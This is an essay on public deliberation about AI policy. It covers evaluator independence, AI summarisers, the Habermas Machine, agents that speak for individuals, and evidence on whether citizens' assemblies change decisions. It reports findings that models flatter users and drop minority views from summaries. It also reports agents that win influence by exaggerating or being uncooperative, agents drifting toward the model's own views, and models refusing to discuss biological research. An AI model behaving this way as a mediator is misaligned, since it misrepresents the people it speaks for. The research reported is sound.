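Intermediaries fail most obviously when they depend on the developers they are supposed to check. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He points out that free use of models is worth a great deal of money, that METR has about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. He also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not legally audit the company.

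METR has disclosed many of these facts itself and has severely criticised Anthropic's evidence, but it has agreed with the company's conclusion about risk in every review described here. That agreement alone doesn't show whether METR is independent, because a captured reviewer would be expected to agree, and so would an honest one if the risk really was low. Its specific criticisms, such as the miscounted survey answer, are better evidence of independence, because a reviewer who only wanted to please the company would have had no reason to publish them.

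Several safeguards would reduce the dependence. The Health Effects Institute's shared funding is one model. Companies could also stop choosing their own reviewers, a practice that experts see as a threat to independence, according to Reuters. They could give up the right to veto publication, as Anthropic has done for METR's embedded team. Evaluators could publish a list of every review they begin, so that people would notice a missing report. But only a legal duty could stop a company from ending access altogether.

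Summaries can distort a message without anyone lying. Anthropic shortened its estimate for the public, METR condensed a long report into a judgement, and a headline condenses METR's judgement into "risk is low". Each step removes doubts and conditions. Doctors catch misunderstandings with teach-back, in which patients repeat the instructions in their own words and the doctor corrects any errors. An explainer could do the same with a dozen lay readers before publishing. An intermediary who summarises the public's views for a developer should show participants the summary first, as Catholic leaders must in a discernment process.

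### Gatekeeping and unchosen speakers

Matias said his guides were easier to spread because Christianity is "so full of gatekeepers and networks". But a bishop or pastor who can share a guide with thousands of people can also withhold it, and can decide which of their worries a developer hears.

The AIDS activists faced a milder version of this problem. Epstein describes how activists who had learned the science grew apart from those who had not, and how others in the movement came to distrust them. Their expertise gave them influence but made them less like the people they spoke for. Movements can limit this by rotating who attends meetings and by sending someone without technical training alongside the specialist. Developers can help by accepting objections from more than one group in each community, so that no single leader controls the community's access to them.

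Many intermediaries also speak for people who never chose them. A union can show that its members elected its officers and can vote them out, whereas a campaign group can usually show only that people donated. Hokmah's founder argues that faith institutions reach more than 65 percent of Americans, but reaching people doesn't give an institution permission to speak for them.

Election is the strongest safeguard, but it would be too slow and formal for most of this work. Unelected speakers can still state whom they consulted, how many people answered and how many disagreed. They can also pass on testimony in people's own words, as Sanders recommended. A developer could investigate a modest claim such as "Eleven of the 40 people at our meeting use a chatbot for medical advice, and three had received dangerous answers." "Our community rejects medical chatbots" sounds more impressive, but to say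 it, the speaker would need to have asked the community.

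## Can AI systems themselves do the mediating?

A pastor or an evaluator can read only a limited number of comments. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can read thousands in minutes, so researchers and governments have begun to try them as intermediaries. They could summarise many people's views, draft a statement that a group can accept, or speak for an individual in a discussion among AI agents. A summary is at least based on a comment the person wrote herself, whereas an agent that speaks for her chooses the words.

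### Summarising many people's views

Polis, the platform Anthropic used in 2023, counts votes on short statements and takes no account of people's reasons. Language models can also work with the reasons. To test how well they do this, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, asked 300 Americans for written opinions on each of ten questions, for a total of 3,000. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would suit policymakers.

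The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to judge summaries from 18 other models. The summaries consistently under-represented minority positions and were also biased by the order in which the model received the opinions. Organisers can't rely on a second chatbot to catch such faults, because when general-purpose models rated the same summaries, the correlation with people's ratings never exceeded 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement). The specially trained judge reached only about 0.48, so the comparison of the 18 models is also approximate.

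Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might merge those 200 under "community impact" or drop them. Even a strictly proportional summary of 100 sentences would give them only two. Proportional space is fair if comments are a kind of vote, but they also carry information, and a single first-hand account may be worth more than hundreds of general complaints.

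Organisers can check for omissions with little effort by having people read a random sample of comments. In Weinberg's example, a sample of 300 would contain about six comments on the neighbourhood, with less than a 1 in 400 chance of containing none. The readers could then check whether the summary mentions the neighbourhood. Weinberg would also bar public bodies from using any tool that fails an independent test of whether it protects rare views about as well as human summarisers do.

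### Washington, D.C.'s platform

In July 2025, Washington, D.C., became the first American city to use Deliberation.io, a platform from the MIT Governance Lab and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. According to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program* (2025), the city used it to gather opinions around a public listening session on AI and promised a report at the end of the pilot.

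The first question was "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" Residents answer it anonymously, read and vote on other people's comments, and respond to follow-up questions. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes the AI's exchange with each user as a Socratic dialogue. Stephen Miller, the city's chief technology officer, says the platform's algorithms bring out a representative range of views instead of amplifying the loudest. The question itself is less balanced, because someone who mainly wants the city to restrict AI has to object to its premise.

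StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, written about four months after the launch, gives no number of participants and names no policy that had changed. The platform doesn't check where people live, which Miller defends because the city also wants to hear from commuters. An MIT researcher on the project said most participants were residents or city employees from all eight wards. Without a lottery, though, the city can't tell how closely participants' views match everyone else's. A DC Government agenda for a November 2025 meeting set aside ten minutes for a new question, so the city was at least continuing the project.

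### Drafting a statement the group can accept

The best-known drafting system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, in groups of up to five. A group considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member wrote a short paragraph giving a position and reasons. The procedure then had these steps:

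1. A language model wrote a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
2. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted from each member's paragraph how that member would rank the candidates.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and showed the group the leading statements.
4. The members ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
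5. The system produced revised statements by the same method, the members ranked them, and finally they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole exercise took about 15 minutes per question. Combining rankings instead of scores prevents members from gaining influence by exaggerating. Suppose three members mildly prefer statement A, rating it 6 and statement B 5, while two members rate B 9 and A 1. B has the higher average, 6.6 against 4, but A wins a ranked vote by three to two. That is the right result if the two were exaggerating, but it ignores how much they cared if they were not.

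Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of people acting as mediators in 56 percent of cases. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, they found the AI statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly different in how well they included the minority's. Groups that used the machine ended up less divided, unlike groups that discussed the question without a mediator. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people selected to match the country's demographics.

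A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), discusses how far these results extend. The first statements had weighed majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight, perhaps because people who disliked the draft had more to say about it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority's influence was an average across many groups, so a lone dissenter in a particular group of five is not guaranteed any.

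The argument for using such a system rests mainly on scale, which the experiment didn't test. A human mediator can handle five opinions but not a thousand. Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement written to win approval from a thousand people might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the system had invented some of the opinions behind it. They suggest working in stages, with a thousand people at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and then among the ten groups. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

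Under this plan, a view can disappear at the first stage. If 100 of the thousand people share an objection and are spread evenly across the tables, each table has one of them, and every table's statement may leave the objection out. If the same 100 people sat together, they would fill ten tables, and the objection would reach the second stage in ten statements. Organisers could reduce the problem by passing on each table's main dissent along with its agreed statement.

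Other critics question the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the training data, the target and the voting method each build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Human facilitation also builds in such ideas, as the Belgian panel showed. But the panel's members could see what a speaker or moderator was doing and object, whereas few people could tell that a voting rule inside the software had put them at a disadvantage.

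### Speaking for an individual

Participants in any of these processes still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* (Low et al., 2026) argues that this work now limits participation more than the mediator's capacity does, because AI has made mediation cheaper without reducing the work for participants. It proposes letting an AI agent take part on a person's behalf.

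The largest test of the idea appeared in November 2026 in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, by Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. In their method, an agent interviews a person about a policy question and then represents her in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and another AI system, the Policy Writer, revises a draft after each round. The researchers hoped agents could attend many more discussions than people have time for, including technical ones.

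They first ran 1,000 discussions on rules for large groups of AI agents working together. The people represented were simulated, with life stories that a language model wrote to match the American population. Agreement came suspiciously easily, with every discussion ending at the earliest possible round and 916 of the 1,000 policies requiring human approval for some kinds of action. The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task in which one person's gain is another's loss.

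Researchers measured an agent's influence by comparing the budget its person wanted with the budget the group adopted. For example, a woman's agent might discuss how to spend money on addressing deepfakes.

| Priority | Her budget | Group's budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools to detect deepfakes | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Teaching people to spot them | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Penalties for posting them | 30 | 25 | 5 |
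| Removal on request | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The differences add up to 30. The researchers halve this, because each point moved from one priority to another would otherwise count twice, and subtract the result from 100, which gives her a similarity score of 85. A score of 100 would mean that the group adopted her budget exactly, and 0 that the two budgets had no spending in common.

The researchers started 6,000 discussions and kept 5,947, dropping the 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. They varied each agent's instructions at random. Agents gained influence when they wrote longer messages, when they were less cooperative, when they stated their person's preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later in the round. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, though less than stating them accurately. An instruction to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Of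 the five models, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

In a second run of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget's similarity to a person's own averaged 75.0 points when the person had an agent in the group and 68.8 when they did not. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, and every step down the ten-step scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If these effects simply add up, a blunt agent writing 100 words per message would score about 6.5 points higher than a very agreeable one writing five, roughly the gap between having an average agent and having none.

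Sanders found that confident, high-status jurors had more influence. With AI agents, the advantage would similarly go to people who know how to instruct them. If everyone learned how, nobody would gain an advantage, and discussions would get longer and the agents more stubborn. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same limited number of messages to use at any time, but they haven't tested this.

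### What participants thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 814 Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and excluded 68 who failed an attention check. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. The remaining 746 people each tried three processes in random order, on AI safety topics such as cybersecurity, privacy and education. In direct discussion, the person joined four AI agents that played other members of the public. In the agent process, an agent interviewed the person and took part in their place. In the single-AI process, one system interviewed the person, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

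Most people preferred to take part themselves. When participants compared the three processes at the end, they rated direct discussion 7.6 out of ten on average, the agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. According to the paper's summary, agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent figure depends on the measure of satisfaction. The table gives the advantages in standard deviations so that different scales can be compared.

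| Measure | Agent's advantage over single AI | Direct discussion's advantage over single AI | Share of the gap the agent closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | About 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | About 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The difference in fairness between the agent process and direct discussion was not statistically significant. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". People whose agents argued more assertively liked the agent process better, which will tempt designers to build agents that gain undue influence. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the system in this way.

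"Direct discussion" meant one person talking with four AI agents, and some participants struggled to keep up. No participant deliberated with another person, so their evenly split answers about how an agent would compare with a discussion among humans were guesses. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether agents could stand in for a citizens' assembly. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

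### Narrow values and interested suppliers

Language models have biases that may affect how they mediate. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports AI-assisted deliberation but cites research showing that models lean towards Western cultural values and tend to flatter their users. A biased summariser may treat an unfamiliar reason as minor, and a biased drafting system may misjudge what its owner's critics would accept. Tessler and colleagues note that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages.

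Agents may also drift. Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents assigned political positions moved towards the model's own leanings as a debate went on. The satisfaction of participants in Anthis and colleagues' own study is only weak reassurance, because American users of online survey sites are among the people these models should understand best. A fairer test would use people in Nairobi or Manila. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants how the model has ranked the statements on their behalf and letting them correct it. That would help only people who have time to check, and the agents were partly meant to save them time.

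The companies whose conduct is under discussion also make the tools. Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine and co-wrote the agent study, in which a Gemini model drafted every policy. If Gemini summarised the public's comments on whether Google should release a stronger Gemini, Google's training could bias the summary even if nobody intended it, and the public would have to trust that it hadn't. Weinberg compares private control of such platforms to privatising the machinery of elections.

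Washington, D.C., chose universities over a commercial vendor, partly so that outsiders could scrutinise the work. But a university's platform may still run on a company's model, and every frontier developer has a stake in AI policy. Organisers could give the same comments to models from competing companies and have people examine the differences between the summaries. This would expose a bias peculiar to one company but miss any that the companies share, such as a preference for light regulation, so people would still need to read a sample of the comments.

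AI mediation may also discourage people who are wary of AI from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it and expected it to be of lower quality. People who saw AI as risky were the most reluctant. Their absence might not change the conclusions much on a subject like pensions, but in a deliberation about AI it would make the public look more favourable to the technology than it is.

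### Losing practice

DemocracyNext objects that AI mediation can deprive people of practice in deliberating. It lists seven "muscles" that assemblies exercise: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (being open about one's feelings and staying with discomfort), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It borrows a test from the scientist David Krakauer, who asks whether people keep a skill when the tool is gone. People who train on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus strengthens the skill. By this standard, DemocracyNext thinks agents that speak for people are the worst case, since those people exercise none of the seven. It also doubts that the Habermas Machine's procedure counts as deliberation, because participants never meet.

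There is still little evidence of a lasting loss. DemocracyNext cites an experiment in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading performed worse once the help stopped, but those are solitary tasks, and a short experiment can't show what happens over years. The agent study is more directly relevant. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. The difference is statistically significant but small, and some of the change in the agent process probably came from the interview, which made people explain themselves.

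It also matters what the tool replaces. Few people will ever be invited to an assembly, and someone whose agent answers a consultation she would have ignored loses no practice in deliberating. People do lose that practice when an organiser who could have brought them together uses their agents instead to save money. Some tools avoid this loss by leaving the discussion to the members. In Japanese assemblies, members have used a program called Cartographer after hearing an expert. It prompts each member to say what they think and what they don't yet understand, and each table reviews the answers on a screen before talking. In the Luxembourg town of Esch-sur-Alzette, a citizens' assembly of 40 people worked in seven languages. An AI tool produced a summary of the day in each member's own language, which a facilitator checked before members received it.

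## Do these processes change decisions, or only make them look legitimate?

Organisers can run a fair lottery, invite experts who disagree and summarise every comment accurately, but the convener may still do what it had planned. Four questions help to show whether a process had any influence: was the decision still open when the public took part, did the convener promise to answer the recommendations, does the outcome differ from what the convener had planned, and can anyone trace that difference to the public's input rather than to a lobby, an election or a news story?

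Public deliberation is more likely to influence a decision if the decision is still open and the decision-maker has promised to reply. Neither condition guarantees influence, and deliberation can have influence without a reply. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which mixed citizens chosen by lottery with politicians, made 12 recommendations on reforming the lower house of parliament. A table on politicalreform.ie lists no formal response from the government, yet most of the changes took effect in June 2016.

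Participation-washing is the use of public consultation to make a decision look legitimate without letting the consultation affect it. A convener does this when its process fails the tests but it still presents the outcome as one the public helped to shape. A plan can also stay unchanged because the public agreed with it, so the question is whether a different answer from the public would have changed the decision.

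### Gene technology, GM crops and embryos

Older technologies are useful here because their outcomes are known. Denmark began holding consensus conferences in 1987. For each one, the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, chose about 15 lay people, mostly volunteers, to get a mix of ages, jobs and regions. They prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public, and wrote a joint report, which they presented to journalists and politicians.

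Denmark's 1987 panel discussed gene technology in industry and agriculture and opposed the genetic engineering of animals. Parliament then kept animal projects out of the country's first biotechnology research programme. This is the usual example of a conference that worked, because the decision was still open and the result was concrete. But it is hard to show that the panel caused the exclusion, because Danish politicians were already wary of the technology and had passed one of the world's first gene technology laws the year before. Simon Joss, who studied the conferences' impact in 1998, found that members of parliament generally knew about them, but that only some had led to parliamentary debate or action.

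Britain held a much larger exercise on genetically modified crops, GM Nation?, in the summer of 2003. It included more than 600 meetings and received about 37,000 feedback forms. In more than half of the forms, respondents opposed growing GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Anyone could send in a form, so the organisers also convened 77 people in small groups that met twice, two weeks apart. These participants' concerns hardened as they learned more. A separate academic survey found that the wider public was more ambivalent than the people who sent in forms.

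The government replied in writing in March 2004, as it had promised. It refused a general ban, approved one GM maize in principle, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because farm trials had shown that growing them harmed wildlife. The trial results were published in October 2003, three months after the debate ended, so participants could not discuss them. European law also required each crop to be judged on evidence of risk, so general public opposition was not a valid reason to refuse one.

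Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because it thought the government's conditions made the crop uneconomic, and two decades later British farmers still weren't growing GM crops commercially. This outcome fit the public's hostility to GM crops, but it doesn't show that the debate influenced the decision. The official reasons were wildlife and cost, and that hostility probably had its effect mainly through supermarkets, which had stopped selling GM food years before the debate.

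The consultation on mitochondrial donation came closer to passing the tests. This fertility treatment uses part of a donor's egg to stop a mother passing on a serious genetic disease. A 2008 law let ministers permit it if both houses of parliament agreed. In 2012 ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics, to find out what the public thought. The authority surveyed about 1,000 people, received more than 1,800 answers to an open questionnaire, and held workshops in which each group met twice. In 2013 it reported broad support for the treatment if it was strictly regulated. Parliament legalised it in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords.

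The decision was open and had a definite next step, but ministers already leaned towards legalisation, so the outcome did not clearly differ from the plan. Critics also noted that the open questionnaire had attracted far more opposition than the workshops, which left it unclear whose view counted as the public's. Organised campaigns can flood an open questionnaire, so it was reasonable to give the workshops more weight, but that choice would have been more convincing if the authority had fixed the weights before it saw the answers. The process doesn't look like participation-washing, because members of parliament were free to vote against the treatment and a hostile public would have given many of them a reason to.

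### France's climate convention

In 2018 a planned rise in the carbon tax helped set off the Yellow Vest protests in France. President Emmanuel Macron responded by convening the Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lottery proposed ways to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The Convention lasted nine months, cost €6.7 million, and had its own lawyers to turn proposals into legal text. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who describe the process in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022), were among 30 researchers, including Landemore, who observed the sessions.

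Macron promised to send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. In June 2020 the members approved 149 of them and rejected one, a 28-hour working week. A week later Macron accepted 146. He refused a lower motorway speed limit, a 4 percent tax on dividends, and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

Far fewer of the proposals survived unchanged. The government rewrote them as a bill, and members of the lower house tabled more than 7,000 amendments before parliament agreed on a law in July 2021. A comparison by the consultancy Carbone 4 shows how the bill differed from the proposals. To reduce packaging, the Convention wanted shops of all sizes to sell half of their products in bulk by 2030, whereas the bill required large shops to devote a fifth of their floor space to bulk sales by then. The government itself estimated that the bill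 would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, and its climate advisers thought even that was too optimistic.

In February 2021 the members met again to grade the government's response. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10, though about 20 of them seem to have voted zero on everything in protest. They rated citizens' assemblies in general at 7.6.

*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) gave a later, more favourable count, finding that the government had implemented 20 percent of the recommendations and another 51 percent in a modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and was more likely to act on detailed proposals. Some of the Convention's ideas had not been part of the political debate before it met, which is good evidence that the citizens influenced what the government considered.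 The European Climate Foundation, which commissioned the study, had an interest in a favourable result because its chief executive, Laurence Tubiana, had co-chaired the Convention's governing committee.

Macron's promise helps explain why the members were so disappointed. If he had asked only for advice, adopting 20 percent of their proposals intact and half in part would have looked respectable. But he had promised something that only parliament could deliver. The members had also voted against sending their technical measures to a referendum, which would have given the public the final say. Macron supported a referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution, but the two houses of parliament didn't agree to it.

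### How many recommendations survive?

Nobody has a reliable worldwide figure for how often authorities carry out the recommendations of deliberative processes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, came closest in 2020 when it collected almost 300 processes, but it had data on implementation for only 55. In about three-quarters of those 55, public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in about one in ten they had carried out none. The other processes probably did worse, because authorities that ignored a process had little reason to keep records.

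Most studies of individual processes compare the text of the recommendations with that of later laws and plans. *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* (Vrydagh, 2022) applied this method to a panel of 40 residents who advised on transport in Brussels in 2017 and produced 74 ideas for the region's ten-year plan.

| Process | What the researchers checked | Adopted in full | Adopted in part or modified | Not adopted |
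|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels transport panel | Draft plan, 2019 | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Brussels transport panel | Final plan, 2020 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| French climate convention | Implementation, as of 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because writing an idea into a plan is easier than carrying it out. They also don't show how many of the ideas officials would have adopted anyway. To find out, Vrydagh compared the panel's ideas with the governing coalition's programme and the transport minister's party manifesto, both written before the panel. An idea can repeat what officials already wanted, add detail to it, introduce something new, reverse their course, or lead them to drop a plan.

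In Brussels, 44 of the panel's 74 ideas repeated or added to existing plans, 30 were new, and none would have reversed or stopped anything. The draft plan fully adopted 25 of the 44 (57 percent) but only 7 of the 30 new ones (23 percent). Even those seven may not have been new to the officials who drafted the plan, since when Vrydagh interviewed them, they couldn't remember learning a single new idea from the panel.

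The officials still thought the panel had mattered a great deal. The plan restricted cars, much of the press coverage was hostile, and the panel's support convinced them that ordinary residents were on their side. One called its report "a godsend". Vrydagh concludes that it also helped persuade ministers to approve the plan. The panel did make an existing policy look more legitimate, which sounds like participation-washing, but the regional parliament had convened it and the officials had little control over what it wrote. Ministers learned something true from its support. The officials had presented their main ideas to the panel, though, which may explain some of the agreement.

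Spain provides the best evidence on which proposals succeed. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2017), Font, Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from 39 local processes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. At least three years later, they used documents and 162 interviews to check what the town had done. Proposals were more likely to be carried out if they were cheap, did not challenge existing policy, and had the full support of local politicians and civil servants. The town's size and wealth made no significant difference. Proposals also did better if they came from well-run processes or from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend money the town has already set aside.

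These results mean that a high adoption rate can be a bad sign. If an assembly recommends only what its convener already wanted, every proposal may be adopted without changing anything. An assembly that secures three difficult changes out of ten proposals has achieved more. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British climate research centre, concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy. It suggests that governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their normal procedures.

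### What went with influence

Timing mattered in most of these cases. The Danish panel reported while parliament was still settling its research programme, and the Brussels panel reported while officials were still drafting. British participants debated GM crops before the trial results existed and under rules that left the government little room to act. Starting early can make influence harder to measure, since there may be no written plan to compare with the outcome.

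Deliberation is also more likely to change decisions when the law requires someone to take a formal step afterwards. Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so when an assembly recommends an amendment, parliament has to put it to voters or visibly decline. According to Democracy Technologies' *Citizens’ assemblies not made to legislate*, parliament had approved referendums on four assembly recommendations since 2012, and three of them changed the constitution. In March 2024, however, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, after the government had weakened the assembly's wording on care.

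A modest legal requirement may be enough to get an official response. Under the terms of reference for Ireland's 99-member assembly on biodiversity loss, its recommendations went to a parliamentary committee. The assembly's chair, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026), reports in *Reflections from the Chair* that the committee endorsed all of them and the government later supported all but ten. Supporting recommendations is easier than carrying them out, though, and it will take years to see how much the government does.

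A sponsor needs power over the decision. Committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019, but ministers controlled the policy. According to openDemocracy's *Scrutiny and citizens' assemblies*, the government promised a "comprehensive and point-by-point response", and a Commons committee later criticised the government for not providing one. Macron had far more power than a committee, but he couldn't commit parliament. In *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, a study of cases in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025) also stress close ties to political decision-makers and firm commitment from them.

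Media attention has had less consistent effects. It makes ignoring a recommendation more embarrassing, which is one reason the Danish panels presented their reports to the press. Carnegie Endowment (2020), comparing the French and British climate assemblies, argued that assemblies need genuine public debate that reaches all parts of society. The French Convention was widely covered, and by June 2020 two-thirds of French people had heard of it. But Giraudet and colleagues concluded that it had failed to generate significant public support. A poll that June did find majorities for most of its main proposals, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as support. The Convention's fame also made it easier for opponents to target. Attention probably helps most when a vote is coming, because politicians then have a reason to care what viewers think.

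### Limits of the evidence

Researchers tend to study famous assemblies. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, a summary by a group that promotes public participation, draws on 66 studies, while more than 700 assemblies have taken place since 2004. Font and colleagues reduced the bias toward famous cases by choosing theirs at random within categories, but they still started from processes that had left some public record. Many of the researchers also support assemblies, and the people who know most about a process often helped to run it.

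The date of the count also matters. By early 2021 only about a tenth of the French proposals had taken effect, so a count made then would have missed much of the Convention's influence. A very late count can overstate that influence, because after five years a government may adopt an idea for reasons unrelated to the citizens who proposed it.

Even when a policy matches an assembly's recommendation word for word, the assembly may not have caused it. Suppose an assembly asks for independent audits of AI companies and parliament requires them a year later. The assembly may have persuaded parliament, or both may have responded to the same accident. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the assembly, so they rely on interviews with people who have reasons to exaggerate. Ministers like to say that they listened, while officials may prefer to say that they already had the idea.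 A convener could make the question much easier to answer by publishing its draft decision before the public meets and then explaining each change.

It is also unclear how much damage is done when authorities ignore a mini-public's recommendations. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) noted that earlier research on whether mini-publics make decisions seem more legitimate had not considered this. A convener tempted to consult for show should take the possible damage seriously.

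### How the AI processes score

The AI processes are recent, so some of these results may change.

| Process | Was the decision still open? | Did the convener promise a reply? | Did the outcome change? | Can anyone trace the change to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juries on AI explanations, UK, 2019 | Yes, the regulator was preparing guidance | Unclear | Probably, in the guidance | Partly |
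| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Yes for a research model, less clearly for Claude | No | Slightly, by one principle in Claude 3 | Yes |
| Belgian citizen panel, 2024 | Partly, since EU negotiators had settled the AI Act's main terms | Reactions at a ceremony | No known change | No |
| Taiwan's deliberative poll, 2024 | Yes | Unclear | Parliament passed a matching law | Uncertain, as scam adverts were already a grievance |
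| OpenAI's survey of rankings, 2025 | Yes | No known promise, but it did reply | Yes, in parts of the Model Spec | Yes |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | No particular decision was pending | No | No known change | No |
| Washington, D.C.'s platform, 2025 | Unclear | A report, but no reply to each proposal | No known change | No |
| Anthropic's religious consultations, 2025–26 | Yes, a new constitution is in preparation | No | One experiment, but no announced change to the constitution | Partly, for the experiment |
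| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

None of these processes clearly passes all four tests. Snohomish has the best chance because it already passes the first two. But its question was the narrowest, and the Spanish evidence suggests the council will most easily adopt the recommendations that cost least and disturb no existing practice.

The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises have the clearest trail from public input to a changed document. Both companies had written principles to compare with the public's views, which most governments in these examples did not. But a company can pass the traceability test by changing a single sentence, so it also matters how important the change was and what the company turned down.

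Belgium's panel comes closest to participation-washing. It met too late to shape the AI Act, and observers criticised the wording of its question and the choice of speakers. However, the Belgian government never claimed that the panel had written the Act. It would be participation-washing if a minister later cited the panel as evidence that citizens had approved the Act.

Anthropic's consultations with religious thinkers can't be judged until the company publishes its next constitution. Anyone can then compare it with the January version, but only Anthropic and its guests will know which changes came from the meetings. With the guests' consent, the company could publish the suggestions it received and say what it did with each one.

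## What institutions have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Most public exercises on AI have been one-off events, after which the conveners alone decided what to do with the results. Researchers and campaigners have proposed longer-lasting institutions, which differ in who convenes them, who takes part, what they may decide, whether the results are binding, and what they cost.

### Landemore's three tiers

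Landemore would prefer to hold in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly. She called for this earlier with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister when the country held its deliberative poll. In August 2026, she proposed three tiers that would run at different speeds because she worried that AI may advance too fast for this process.

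The fastest tier is a worldwide consultation through chatbots. The heads of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would convene it, because no government has direct contact with as many people. Their chatbots would ask users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short draft of principles. The draft would also show where regions disagree, for example if Western users stress data privacy while users in Africa and India put development first.

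In the middle tier, people would discuss the draft with one another live online, helped by AI facilitators, and could replace parts of it. Landemore wants Meta to turn its Community Forums into a standing global institution for this purpose. The slowest tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Governments would pay for the national stage and commit to acting on its results, and the UN would convene the global assembly.

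Landemore concedes that a text based on the answers of chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. But women won the vote largely through parliaments and amendment procedures that already existed. In her plan, correction depends on the slower tiers, which need many governments to agree and pay. If those tiers never happen, the only text in circulation will be one that AI companies collected from their own customers.

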